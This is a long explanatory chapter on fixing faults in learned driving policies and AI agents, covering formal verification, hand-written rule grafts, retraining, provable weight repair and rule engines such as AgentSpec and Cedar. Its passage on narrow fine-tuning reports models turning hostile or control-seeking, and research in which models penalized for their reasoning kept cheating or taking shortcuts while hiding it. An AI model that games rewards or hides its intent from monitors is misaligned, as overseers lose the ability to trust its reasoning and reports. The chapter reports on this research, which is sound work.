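*Formal verification* covers every input in a stated range, while a test checks only the inputs someone chose. Engineers commonly use an SMT solver such as Z3, which takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist. To check the yellow-light rule, they could describe a violation as a speed and a distance at which the car could stop on a dry road and could not reach the line before red, but the output is GO. With the snow settings, the solver could return 20 m/s and 80 m. If no such values exist, the solver proves that the rule never commits this violation at any speed and distance in the range.

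Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used a solver to find and repair a fault in a learned policy. Their algorithm, VIPER, turns a neural network into a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. It records what the network does in many situations and fits a tree to those choices, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would have worse consequences. It then runs the tree, collects the network's choices in the new situations it reaches, and fits another tree.

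VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball in play. The solver Z3 still found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss if the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues added one rule at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. They then used Z3 to prove that the repaired tree never loses when the ball starts in the upper half of the screen within a set range of speeds. Each check took about five seconds. The added rule is much like a graft, but it sits on top of a readable tree instead of a neural network.

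Neural networks are harder to verify than decision trees. For the full Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change before the policy chose a different action. For a tree of 769 nodes, this took under three seconds per situation. For a neural network, the best tool of the time took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that verification time still rises steeply with the size of the network.

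These proofs have limits that also apply to driving rules:

- **They need a model of the world.** The Pong proof relies on exact equations for the ball, and there are no such equations for traffic.
- **They may cover only a short time.** VIPER's proof for balancing a pole on a moving cart covers the first ten time steps and simplifies the physics. *VESPA* (2026), a newer method, also needs known physics and a time limit, and its proofs for the same task end before step 200.
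- **They start from a short list of measurements.** VIPER's trees receive positions and speeds instead of pixels. Kohler and colleagues converted networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, which nearly always matched the originals on simple control tasks. None solved Seaquest, a game described by 180 numbers, and a camera image contains millions.

A proof about a simplified copy also doesn't automatically hold for the original network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) gives a worst-case bound,

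p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε,

where each p is the probability of a bad event, H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the share of decisions on which tree and network differ. If they differ on 1% of decisions and a run has 100 steps, the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. In simulation, the two were much closer, with collisions in 0.3% of runs for the tree and 0.2% for the network. That is good evidence from testing, but it isn't a proof about the network.

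A red-light rule avoids the copying problem because the code that engineers verify is the code that runs in the car. But the proof still depends on its assumptions. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller describe their car's decisions as provably safe under reasonable assumptions in *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*. The decisions are based on the positions and speeds that perception supplies, and on the assumption that no pedestrian moves faster than 5.02 m/s, the 99th percentile in a set of recordings. Using the 99th percentile is sensible because the highest recorded speed, 15 m/s, was an obvious error, but the proof does not cover a child who sprints into the road at 6 m/s.

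### A million red lights

A proof about the red-light rule has the form "if the detector reports the red light and the brakes respond as expected, the car does not cross the line". The number of violations therefore can't exceed the number of approaches in which at least one of those conditions fails.

Suppose a fleet makes a million approaches to red lights. The policy alone would run 2% of them, or 20,000, and the detector misses the light in 0.1%, or 1,000. If the brakes always work and the rule corrects every error at a light that the detector reports, the remaining violations all come from those 1,000 approaches, where the policy decides alone. Their number is

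N × m × f,

where N is the number of approaches, m is the share of lights that the detector misses, and f is the share of those missed lights that the policy runs.

If the policy's errors are independent of the detector's misses, f is the usual 2%, and 20 violations remain. But if the same glare causes both to fail, the policy might run half of the missed lights, which leaves 500 violations. This is 97.5% fewer than without the rule, but 25 times as many as an engineer would predict by multiplying the two error rates. If the policy ran every light that the detector missed, 1,000 violations would remain, which is the upper bound given by the proof.

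A second detector can therefore help more than a better rule. Suppose a bug makes the rule fail to correct 1% of the policy's errors at lights that the detector reports. The engineers can fix the bug or add a second detector that misses 1% of lights, independently of the glare and of the first detector.

| Design | Violations if errors are independent | Violations if glare misleads both |
|---|---|---|
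| Bug in rule, one detector | 220 | 695 |
| Bug fixed, one detector | 20 | 500 |
| Bug in rule, two detectors | 200 | 205 |
| Bug fixed, two detectors | fewer than 1 | 5 |

If the errors are independent, fixing the bug removes 200 violations, while adding the second detector removes only 20. With shared glare, fixing the bug removes 195 and adding the detector removes 490. Engineers need to estimate f to decide which repair to make first. They can do this by finding missed lights in recordings and counting how often the policy proposed to cross in those cases.

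A second camera pointing the same way would probably suffer from the same glare. Neither radar nor an ordinary laser scanner can detect the color of a light. Some traffic signals broadcast their state by radio, which would be a more independent source. The car should then stop if either source reports red, but it would also stop for false alarms from either one. If each source wrongly reports red at 0.1% of green lights, the car makes nearly 2,000 needless stops in a million green approaches, instead of 1,000 with one source.

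### What an override log can show

The graft's code already compares the rule's decision with the policy's proposal, so it can easily save both. For the car described earlier that was waiting two meters short of the line, the record might be:

```
rule:     red_light_hold, version 4
inputs:   light = red, distance to line = 2.0 m, speed = 0 m/s
policy:   path ending 8.0 m ahead
command:  hold
```

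Corrections made by the guard tested on TransFuser v6 can similarly be traced to individual rules. With such records, a computer can sort thousands of incidents by whether the detector reported red, whether the policy proposed to cross, and whether the rule intervened. NHTSA asked Tesla similar questions about each crash.

A log of overrides leaves out the most dangerous cases, however. In the example with shared glare and a working rule, it would contain 19,500 successful corrections but none of the 500 violations, because the rule never applied in those cases. It may also be unclear why the number of overrides changes. If it falls by half after a software update, the policy may have improved, or the detector may be missing more lights. Engineers can tell which happened if the car also records each time it passes a signal on its map without detecting it.

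### Changing one rule at a time

If an engineer changes the yellow-light rule's preference from GO to STOP, a reviewer can work out which cars this affects. With the values used earlier for a computer-controlled car, the option zone at 20 m/s runs from 56 to 70 m before the line. A car crosses that zone in 0.7 s, so with a 90 s signal cycle, the change affects about one in 130 approaches at that speed. The reviewer can then concentrate on those cases, including the risk from a vehicle close behind.

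If the change turns out badly, the engineer can restore the old line of code. This restores the car's earlier behavior exactly, provided nothing else has changed, because the policy's parameters are still the same. The change is also easy to describe to a regulator. For example, Waymo could state the repair in its school-bus filing as a single new priority.

A change is harder to undo if the policy has come to depend on the rule, and even a small edit can affect other rules by changing how the car moves. Engineers therefore need to repeat the verification and closed-loop tests after every change. Verifying a small rule may take only seconds, as it did for the Pong tree, so engineers can run that step automatically before anyone approves the edit.

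### What standards and law ask for

The standard closest to a graft is ASTM F3269, which covers *runtime assurance* for aircraft systems with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor can switch from the complex function to a trusted recovery function. Developers can then concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

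Standards for cars are less specific about design. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring after release. A proof about a red-light rule can be evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer must also justify the proof's assumptions, including the error rate assumed for the detector.

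In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, monitor and report how their cars perform on the road, and store safety-relevant data. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the earlier draft, describes the safety case, rather than a single performance measure, as the core of the approach. Neither account mentions a requirement to use hand-written rules.

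The data requirements could help investigators. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes a May proposal to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, which is long enough to include a whole yellow light. But video alone won't show whether the rule or the policy produced the command, so an investigator would still need something like the override record above.

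Change control may get more attention later. A November 2026 presentation to a UN working group, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes a management system for AI that would cover verification, model changes and monitoring in operation. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the June regulations but called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

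The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill introduced in February. The draft that a House committee discussed in January would require a safety case for every automated driving system, though manufacturers could certify their own, Smart Cities Dive reports. NHTSA had proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, but withdrew it, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). One of the equipment rules that NHTSA proposed this year, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), would drop the gear display for cars without manual controls.

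### False confidence

Critics can object that a readable rule makes the whole car seem better understood than it is. A reviewer who read and approved twenty lines of code may trust a system whose other decisions nobody can read. The experiments with people give this objection some support. Participants were confident in wrong answers about formal rules, and people had more trouble correcting a model's large errors when they could see its formula.

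Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily help. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were more common in decision tasks than in creative ones.

Removing the rule would not make the policy easier to inspect. The car would run more red lights, and reviewers would lose a part they can check. The danger is that people may claim too much for the rule. "Our red-light behavior is proved safe" is misleading if the proof assumes a perfect detector. A manufacturer could instead report that the rule stops the car at every red light it detects, that the detector misses one light in 1,000, and that the policy runs half of those. Anyone can then calculate that the car will run about 500 of every million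 red lights it approaches.

This answer works only if the people who decide whether to trust the car see the figures and notice the exceptions. In the apartment study, people corrected the model's errors better once the screen highlighted the unusual cases. A reviewer could likewise start an audit with the missed lights, before reading the rule or its proof.

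## Could the policy be retrained or edited instead?

A graft leaves the fault in the policy. In the fleet example, the policy still proposes to run 2% of the red lights it approaches, and the rule has to correct it each time. Engineers could instead change the policy's parameters so that it proposes to stop, by changing the reward, training on corrected examples, or calculating new weights directly. They would normally *fine-tune* a large general-purpose model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples.

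### Putting the rule into the reward

Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, wrote half of the yellow-light rule into a reward. It uses the stopping distance from the 1960 model, here called S, with a reaction time of 1.5 s and comfortable braking at 2 m/s². If the light is yellow and the car is farther than S from the line, the simulator places an imaginary stationary car at the line, and the policy earns reward for keeping the right gap to it. If the car is at a distance x that is shorter than S and brakes anyway, each step adds

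(x/S)² − 1

to the reward. This is a loss, and it grows as the car gets closer to the line. When the light is red, the imaginary car is always there.

The reward depends on whether the car can stop comfortably but not on whether it can get through before red (the going condition). At 15 m/s, the comfortable stopping distance S is 78.75 m, and the car covers only 45 m during the 3 s yellow. A car 60 m from the line when the light turns yellow therefore loses 0.42 for every step in which it brakes, but if it holds its speed, it crosses the line one second into the red. It could stop in time at the policy's hardest braking of 4 m/s², which takes 50.6 m with the same reaction time.

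Kumar and colleagues trained two policies on this reward with different algorithms and tested both in 128 simulated approaches with varied start times and initial speeds. Neither policy ran a red light. Training adds up reward over time, so the later penalty for driving into the imaginary car on red may have outweighed the penalty for braking on yellow. Every yellow in the simulation also lasted 3 s, so the policies could learn that duration without receiving the remaining time as an input. They could not rely on this on roads where the yellow duration varies from one signal to the next.

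The researchers also kept a written override outside the reward. If the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than a calculated safe distance, the code brakes at 4 m/s² whatever the policy outputs. They added it because a fully trained policy might still cause a collision. They don't specify whether the override also responds to the imaginary car. If it does, the override may explain some of the clean record at red lights.

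A clean record in 128 runs is also limited evidence. If the runs were a random sample of approaches to red lights, a policy that ran 2.3% of red lights would still have a 5% chance of stopping in all 128.

### Why a reward guarantees nothing

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, tests a traffic-light reward more directly. The Xiaomi team trained policies in simulated traffic built from recorded drives and gave them the true positions of other road users and the true color of each light. Without a reward for obeying lights, the violation rate was 3.88%, excluding scenes where the recorded human driver also broke the rule. Adding the reward and ending a training run at each violation lowered the rate to 2.03%.

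All six of the policy's driving scores fell at the same time, by 1.2 to 3.1 points out of 100. The team doesn't break down the loss, so it could come from delay, as with the guard tested on TransFuser v6, or from something else. The benchmark doesn't count red-light running, so a developer choosing between the two policies by score alone would have rejected the safer one. The team trained the main policy in its report without this reward.

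The remaining 2% can't be perception errors, since the policy received the correct color. A hand-written rule with the same input could have stopped the car in each of those cases, unless the light changed too late for it to brake.

Adding a penalty to the reward makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, because training maximizes the expected total reward. Suppose driving on earns 4 points for progress, entering on red loses 100, and stopping earns nothing. If the probability that the light is red, given the input, is q, driving on earns 4 − 100q points on average, so the best policy drives on whenever q is below 4%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.4%, but the car then also stops when q is between 0.4% and 4%, even if the light is green.

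Xiaomi's result is more likely due to rare situations contributing little to the average score, since uncertainty about the color doesn't explain it. Suppose an awkward junction turns up once in 10,000 approaches and the policy always runs the light there. With a penalty of 100 points, this lowers the average score by 0.01 points per approach. If correcting the fault would make braking slightly rougher everywhere else and lower the average by 0.02 points, training favors keeping the fault. Training time is also limited, and it usually runs out before the policy reaches the best possible average.

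### Training on the rule's own corrections

Each override produces an example that pairs what the car observed with what it should have done. Engineers can add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy. The general method is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011) by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. The policy drives, an expert labels the resulting situations with the right action, and the next round of training includes those labels. The expert is normally a person or a slower program, but a hand-written rule can label its own kind of decision with almost no extra work. In the fleet example, the rule would supply nearly 20,000 corrections per million red lights.

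A policy retrained on the rule's overrides learns the rule's mistakes along with its corrections. In the earlier example with a police officer, 5 of the rule's 105 overrides were wrong, so nearly 5% of the new examples teach the policy to ignore officers. Someone has to find and remove those examples before training.

The override log also contains no corrections for lights that the detector missed. If the policy now runs half of those lights, training on lights that the detector reported may not reduce that rate much. Engineers would have to find the missed lights separately and label them by hand.

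At yellow lights, the new examples can contradict the old ones. If the rule always stops in the option zone but half the recorded drivers go, training on both sets can produce the same half-braking as before. The engineers then have to remove or relabel the old recordings of drivers who went.

### Can the rule then be removed?

If the training works, the policy stops at red lights by itself, and removing the rule would also remove the faults caused by having two controllers. But the policy would need to have learned the rule almost perfectly, and a policy trained to copy a rule usually doesn't match it exactly.

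DriveZero gives an indication of how much performance is lost in copying, although it copies a whole policy instead of a single rule. The Xiaomi team trained a second policy, which uses only cameras, to imitate the paths of the first. On a standard benchmark, the copy scored 94.8 and the original 95.8. On the collision-avoidance part of the score, the copy had 99.0 and the original 99.8, so the shortfall from a perfect score grew from 0.2 to 1.0. Some of that loss comes from using cameras instead of true positions, but it shows that an average score can hide a large relative increase in rare failures. Even a faithful copy keeps the original's errors, and on a harder test that starts the car from disturbed positions, the copy obeyed traffic lights about as well as the original, scoring 98.6 against 98.1.

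Showing that the policy no longer needs the rule takes a lot of driving. To be 95% confident that the policy runs fewer than one red light in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 approaches to red lights without a violation. They can collect this evidence safely by leaving the rule on and counting how often it overrides the policy, as long as they also check the lights that the detector misses.

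There is good reason to keep the rule even if the overrides stop, because the next round of training, perhaps for a different fault, can bring the old fault back. The rule would then correct it from the first day. Removing the rule makes more sense if it often stops the car wrongly, as it does when an officer is directing traffic.

### Repairing weights with a proof

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows how to calculate new weights that provably correct a fault. Its method for correcting faults across whole regions of inputs works on networks made of simple units, such as those that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given set of active units, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so the network is made up of linear pieces, each covering one region of inputs.

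Changing a weight in such a network changes the formula within each piece and also moves the borders between pieces. Together, these changes make a repair very hard to compute. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by using two copies of the network. One copy stays fixed and determines which units are active, while the other computes the output. If they change one layer of the second copy, the output changes in proportion to that change.

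In their small example, a network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair has to bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. With changes p, q and r to three of the weights, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5p and −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r.

The smallest total change that works is p = 0.6, q ≈ 1.13 and r = 0, which gives −0.8 and −0.2. A standard solver finds such changes even for thousands of weights, or proves that no change to that layer is enough. To repair a whole region instead of single inputs, the method imposes the requirement at the corners of every linear piece in the region. The output is linear within each piece, so the requirement then holds throughout the region.

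Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on a network that advises pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The network has five inputs and 13,350 parameters, and it violated a known safety property in some situations. The repair took 21 seconds. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other faulty situations and broke none of 5,466 situations that the network had handled correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the faulty situations (5,250) but broke 650 of the correct ones.

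The proof covers much less than the safety property does. The property covers a five-dimensional region, but the method for finding the linear pieces works only in one or two dimensions on a network of this size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore proved the repair only on ten flat slices through the region. Outside those slices, the evidence comes from tests.

### A graft inside the network

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the output of a small patch network to the original network's output. One part of the patch outputs 1 inside the faulty region and drops quickly to 0 outside it, so it works like a trigger condition. The other part computes the correction.

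In Fu and Li's example, a network's output should stay between 0 and 2, but for the input (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. On the faulty piece, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The patch adds −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers the output to 1.7 and keeps it within the limits over the whole piece. Fu and Li prove that their method always finds a patch for a known fault, and that pieces not touching the repaired one keep exactly the same output.

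They tested it on a simplified collision-avoidance network with the requirement "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn". The network broke this requirement on 87 linear pieces. Patching all of them took 2.5 seconds and lowered overall accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also repaired all 87, but accuracy fell to 85.6%. But each patch adds 66 parameters on average, so patching all 87 pieces adds about 5,700 parameters to a network that had around 3,000.

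For larger networks, Fu and Li attach the patch to a layer near the end. This corrected the classification of up to 50 images in an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The guarantee that distant inputs keep their output then depends on the distance between the network's internal values instead of between the images. Two images that look quite different to a person may have similar internal values, and the patch can then affect both.

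None of these methods is easy to apply to a camera-based policy that runs red lights, because the engineers would have to define the faulty region in terms of the network's inputs. They can define "the intruder is near and on the left" as a range of distances and angles, but nobody can write down the set of all camera images that contain a red light for the car's lane, which is also why a graft needs a detector.

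Later work has extended provable repair to other kinds of network, usually with narrower guarantees. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, repaired text classifiers that small changes of wording had fooled. Each repair corrected the classifier's answers on all of the 47 to 108 listed texts and preserved its answers on 200 to 800 others. The proof covers those texts and very small changes to their internal representation. Accuracy on new, unaltered texts fell, in one case from 98.2% to 91.4% and in another from 99.2% to 83.8%. Without the list of answers to preserve, accuracy fell almost to zero. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers sets of similar inputs, but its provable repair method changes only the network's final layer.

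Editing may also be hard in principle. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most k parameters can make a network correct on every input in a region. If the new values come from a finite list, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, and the paper conjectures that it is among the hardest in that class. Most researchers believe those problems are harder than any in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Practical tools search for an approximate answer, then round it.

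### When narrow training spreads

Engineers usually correct large language models by fine-tuning them, but they can also edit their weights directly. ROME, a 2022 method by Meng and colleagues, changes one weight matrix so that a model gives a new answer about a single fact, such as saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Hsu and colleagues note that such edits have no formal guarantees.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

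Later studies disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among the largest. Most models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually prevented the problem and kept over 90% of task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. The two results are compatible if early stopping works by giving up the last gains in task performance.

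The kind of misbehavior also depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things. The paper treats why the misbehavior spreads as an open question.

Some of the remedies may hide the problem without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies used in practice. All three reduced misbehavior, but some returned when a prompt contained certain cues, including harmless ones. A test without those cues would make the repair look complete.

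These experiments show that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can have broad effects, so engineers need to test behavior well outside the task afterward. But the experiments trained models on bad examples, while a repair trains on good ones, so they don't show that teaching a car to stop at red lights would make it dangerous elsewhere.

Training meant to discourage bad behavior can also fail by teaching a model to hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) deliberately penalized a model for writing about cheating in the reasoning it produces before it answers. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an accidental case, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied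 to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Google uses the case to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A traffic-light penalty could fail in the same way if it relied on an imperfect detector. The policy would receive no penalty for running lights the detector missed, and training might even push it toward lane positions where the detector misses more lights. Xiaomi's simulator avoids this because it has access to each light's true color.

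### What retraining does better

A rule applies only to the situation its authors described, but training can improve behavior in situations nobody listed. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments, a network that read handwritten digits got only 19.5% right when the images were foggy. Fine-tuning on examples with different amounts of fog raised this to 79.5% on new foggy images and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 3.2 points. The best provable repair reached 65.5%, with a 5.9-point drop on clear images. Fine-tuning depended heavily on the training settings, and a less suitable choice lowered accuracy on clear images by 31.4 points.

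A driving policy could generalize in a similar way. If a truck partly hides the traffic light, a policy trained on enough such scenes may slow down because the cars in the next lane are braking. A rule would need another predicate and another condition to do the same. The policy can also start to slow much earlier than a rule that intervenes only when the car has barely enough room to stop, and it avoids a handover between two controllers.

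The condition that a hand-written rule checks can also improve the policy when added to its inputs. When the Xiaomi team gave the policy the traffic light's color, without rewarding it for obeying the light, all six driving scores rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Engineers who have built a detector for a rule might therefore benefit from also feeding its output to the policy the next time they train it.

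Retraining also fits the way companies already work, since they update their policies regularly and can add new examples to the next round. But a new training run can change every parameter, so engineers have to test how the car drives everywhere, not just at traffic lights.

The table compares the repairs. The times are rough, and leave out the testing that each repair needs before release.

| Repair | Speed | Guarantee | Side effects | Coverage | Upkeep |
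|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | hours or days to write a simple rule | holds if the predicates are right and the car responds as assumed | delay, wrong stops, conflicts with the policy | only the described situation | retest when any learned component changes |
| Reward term | a new training run; 21 hours on 96 processors for Xiaomi's small policy | none | can make other driving worse | can extend to similar situations | include and rebalance in every later run |
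| Corrected examples | hours or days, plus time to review the examples | none | copies the rule's mistakes; may disturb older skills | can extend to situations nobody listed | keep the examples for later training |
| Provable weight repair | seconds or minutes on small networks | holds for the stated region or listed inputs | from almost none to a large loss of accuracy | the stated inputs, often some similar ones | recompute after each retraining |
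| Fine-tuning a large model | usually hours or days | none | can change behavior in unrelated tasks | broad but hard to predict | test widely after every run |

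## Does the method carry over to language models and software agents?

Hand-written rules carry over well to a language model's actions, because software can check exactly whether, for example, a payment exceeds a limit. They carry over poorly to its prose, because deciding whether a sentence is defamatory, for instance, takes judgment.

### What plays the part of the stop line

A language model produces text, so it needs a surrounding program to act. Engineers call the combination an *agent*. The program gives the model a list of *tools*, such as a customer search or a refund function. The model uses a tool by writing a *tool call* in a fixed format, for example `refund(customer=4417, amount=80)`. The program reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

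A rule can check an agent's call after the agent writes it and before the call runs. At that point no money has moved, and ordinary code can read the proposed action. The rule can compare the amount with a limit, or look up in the company's records whether the customer bought anything.

This is easier than the car's problem in two respects. The payment system will use the amount in the call, so no detector has to estimate it. And refusing a call usually leaves everything as it was, whereas a car at 20 m/s keeps moving whatever its software does. But code must be able to tell from the call and the records whether the call complies with a policy, which is possible for "a refund above $100 needs approval" but not for "treat customers fairly". *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls policies that code can check in this way "state-decidable".

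A program can also hold back a written reply before the user reads it, so a rule can be applied to text too. But text lacks a ready predicate to test whether the rule applies. To decide that a sentence is defamatory, for example, the software would have to work out whom it is about, what it claims and whether the claim is true.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". Willison (2024) lists five more names that triggered the error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. The errors occurred only in the consumer apps, which is consistent with a rule outside the model.

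Several of these people had complained about false claims. Hood, an Australian mayor, settled with OpenAI after ChatGPT made up damaging stories about him in 2023. Turley, a law professor, wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation and cited a newspaper article that did not exist, as 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* reports. In a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, the journalist Benj Edwards said the filter dates from April 2023, after the Hood settlement, and was meant to prevent such inventions. The Techdirt article had dismissed that explanation as speculation.

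Mind Matters quotes OpenAI confirming that internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer", and that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. According to Particle.news' *ChatGPT's 'David Mayer' Glitch Resolved, But Broader Questions Persist*, OpenAI called the flag a mistake and removed the block on that name, but the other five names still triggered errors.

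The predicate in this filter, "the reply contains this name", is exact, but it is a proxy for "the reply makes a false claim about this person". If 10,000 replies would mention a blocked name and 50 of them would contain a damaging falsehood, the filter stops all 50, along with 9,950 harmless replies. It also blocks replies about other people who share the name, and it doesn't protect anyone whose name isn't on the list. The choice of action made things worse, since the app could have declined to discuss the person and continued the conversation.

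Engineers can use a trained classifier instead of a list of names. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a system in which a text checker returns a score from 0 to 1 and a written rule compares it with a threshold. The comparison is exact, but the score is a learned judgment, so the rule depends on the classifier's accuracy, just as a red-light rule depends on its detector's. The classifier is probably less reliable than a red-light detector, because people disagree far more often about whether a text is defamatory than about whether a light is red.

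### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Rules on actions avoid most of this. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing them. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, and the model proposes the transfer.

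1. *Trigger.* Before the tool runs, the program compares the proposed action with the rule's trigger. The action is a transfer, so the rule applies.
2. *Check.* The program evaluates the predicate. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule acts only if Bob isn't a family member. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes ahead.
3. *Enforce.* If Bob is a new colleague, the program pauses and asks the user, who approves the transfer or cancels it.

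A rule can also stop the agent, replace the proposed action with a preset one, or ask the language model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider returns the decision to a learned policy, so it doesn't guarantee that the fault is corrected.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories, and it tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. The agent's 58 programs in two categories did not contain the requested flaw, and the rules flagged 91% of the rest. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would, judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

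The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. Adding rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects from a list of things that may get wet, which includes houseplants but not laptops. This rule prevented 96 dangerous cases, but it would also block pouring onto any harmless object that nobody had listed.

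In driving software, hand-written rules kept the car within the law in every run of eight scenarios, two of which involved entering an intersection on a yellow or red light. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from the text of the traffic laws, they worked in only five of the eight. Both traffic-light scenarios failed because the generated rule didn't specify the right response to the light.

Checking the predicates took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds, so the added time is negligible unless the rule has to wait for a person.

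The success rates are high partly because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through three AgentSpec rules, which covered file deletion, sending data out and access to system files. These rules had no predicates for the kinds of failures in those runs, such as an agent drifting from its role or replacing the user's goal with a different one.

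### A policy engine in commercial use

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a rule engine for agents called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which was fully released on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The agent's calls to its tools pass through a separate server called a *gateway*, so the rules run outside the agent's code and the model cannot edit them.

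Engineers write the rules in a language called Cedar. Each one either permits or forbids a kind of call under stated conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the order of evaluation:

1. If any "forbid" rule matches the call, the engine denies it.
2. Otherwise, if at least one "permit" rule matches, the engine allows it.
3. If no rule matches, the engine denies it.

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* demonstrates this with a refund tool and one rule that permits refunds below $1,000. The engine allows a $500 request, denies a $2,000 request, and logs both decisions.

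The order in which engineers add the rules makes no difference, and the engine can still reach a decision when rules conflict because denial is always available. In the car, by contrast, a red-light rule and a limit on braking could together rule out every command.

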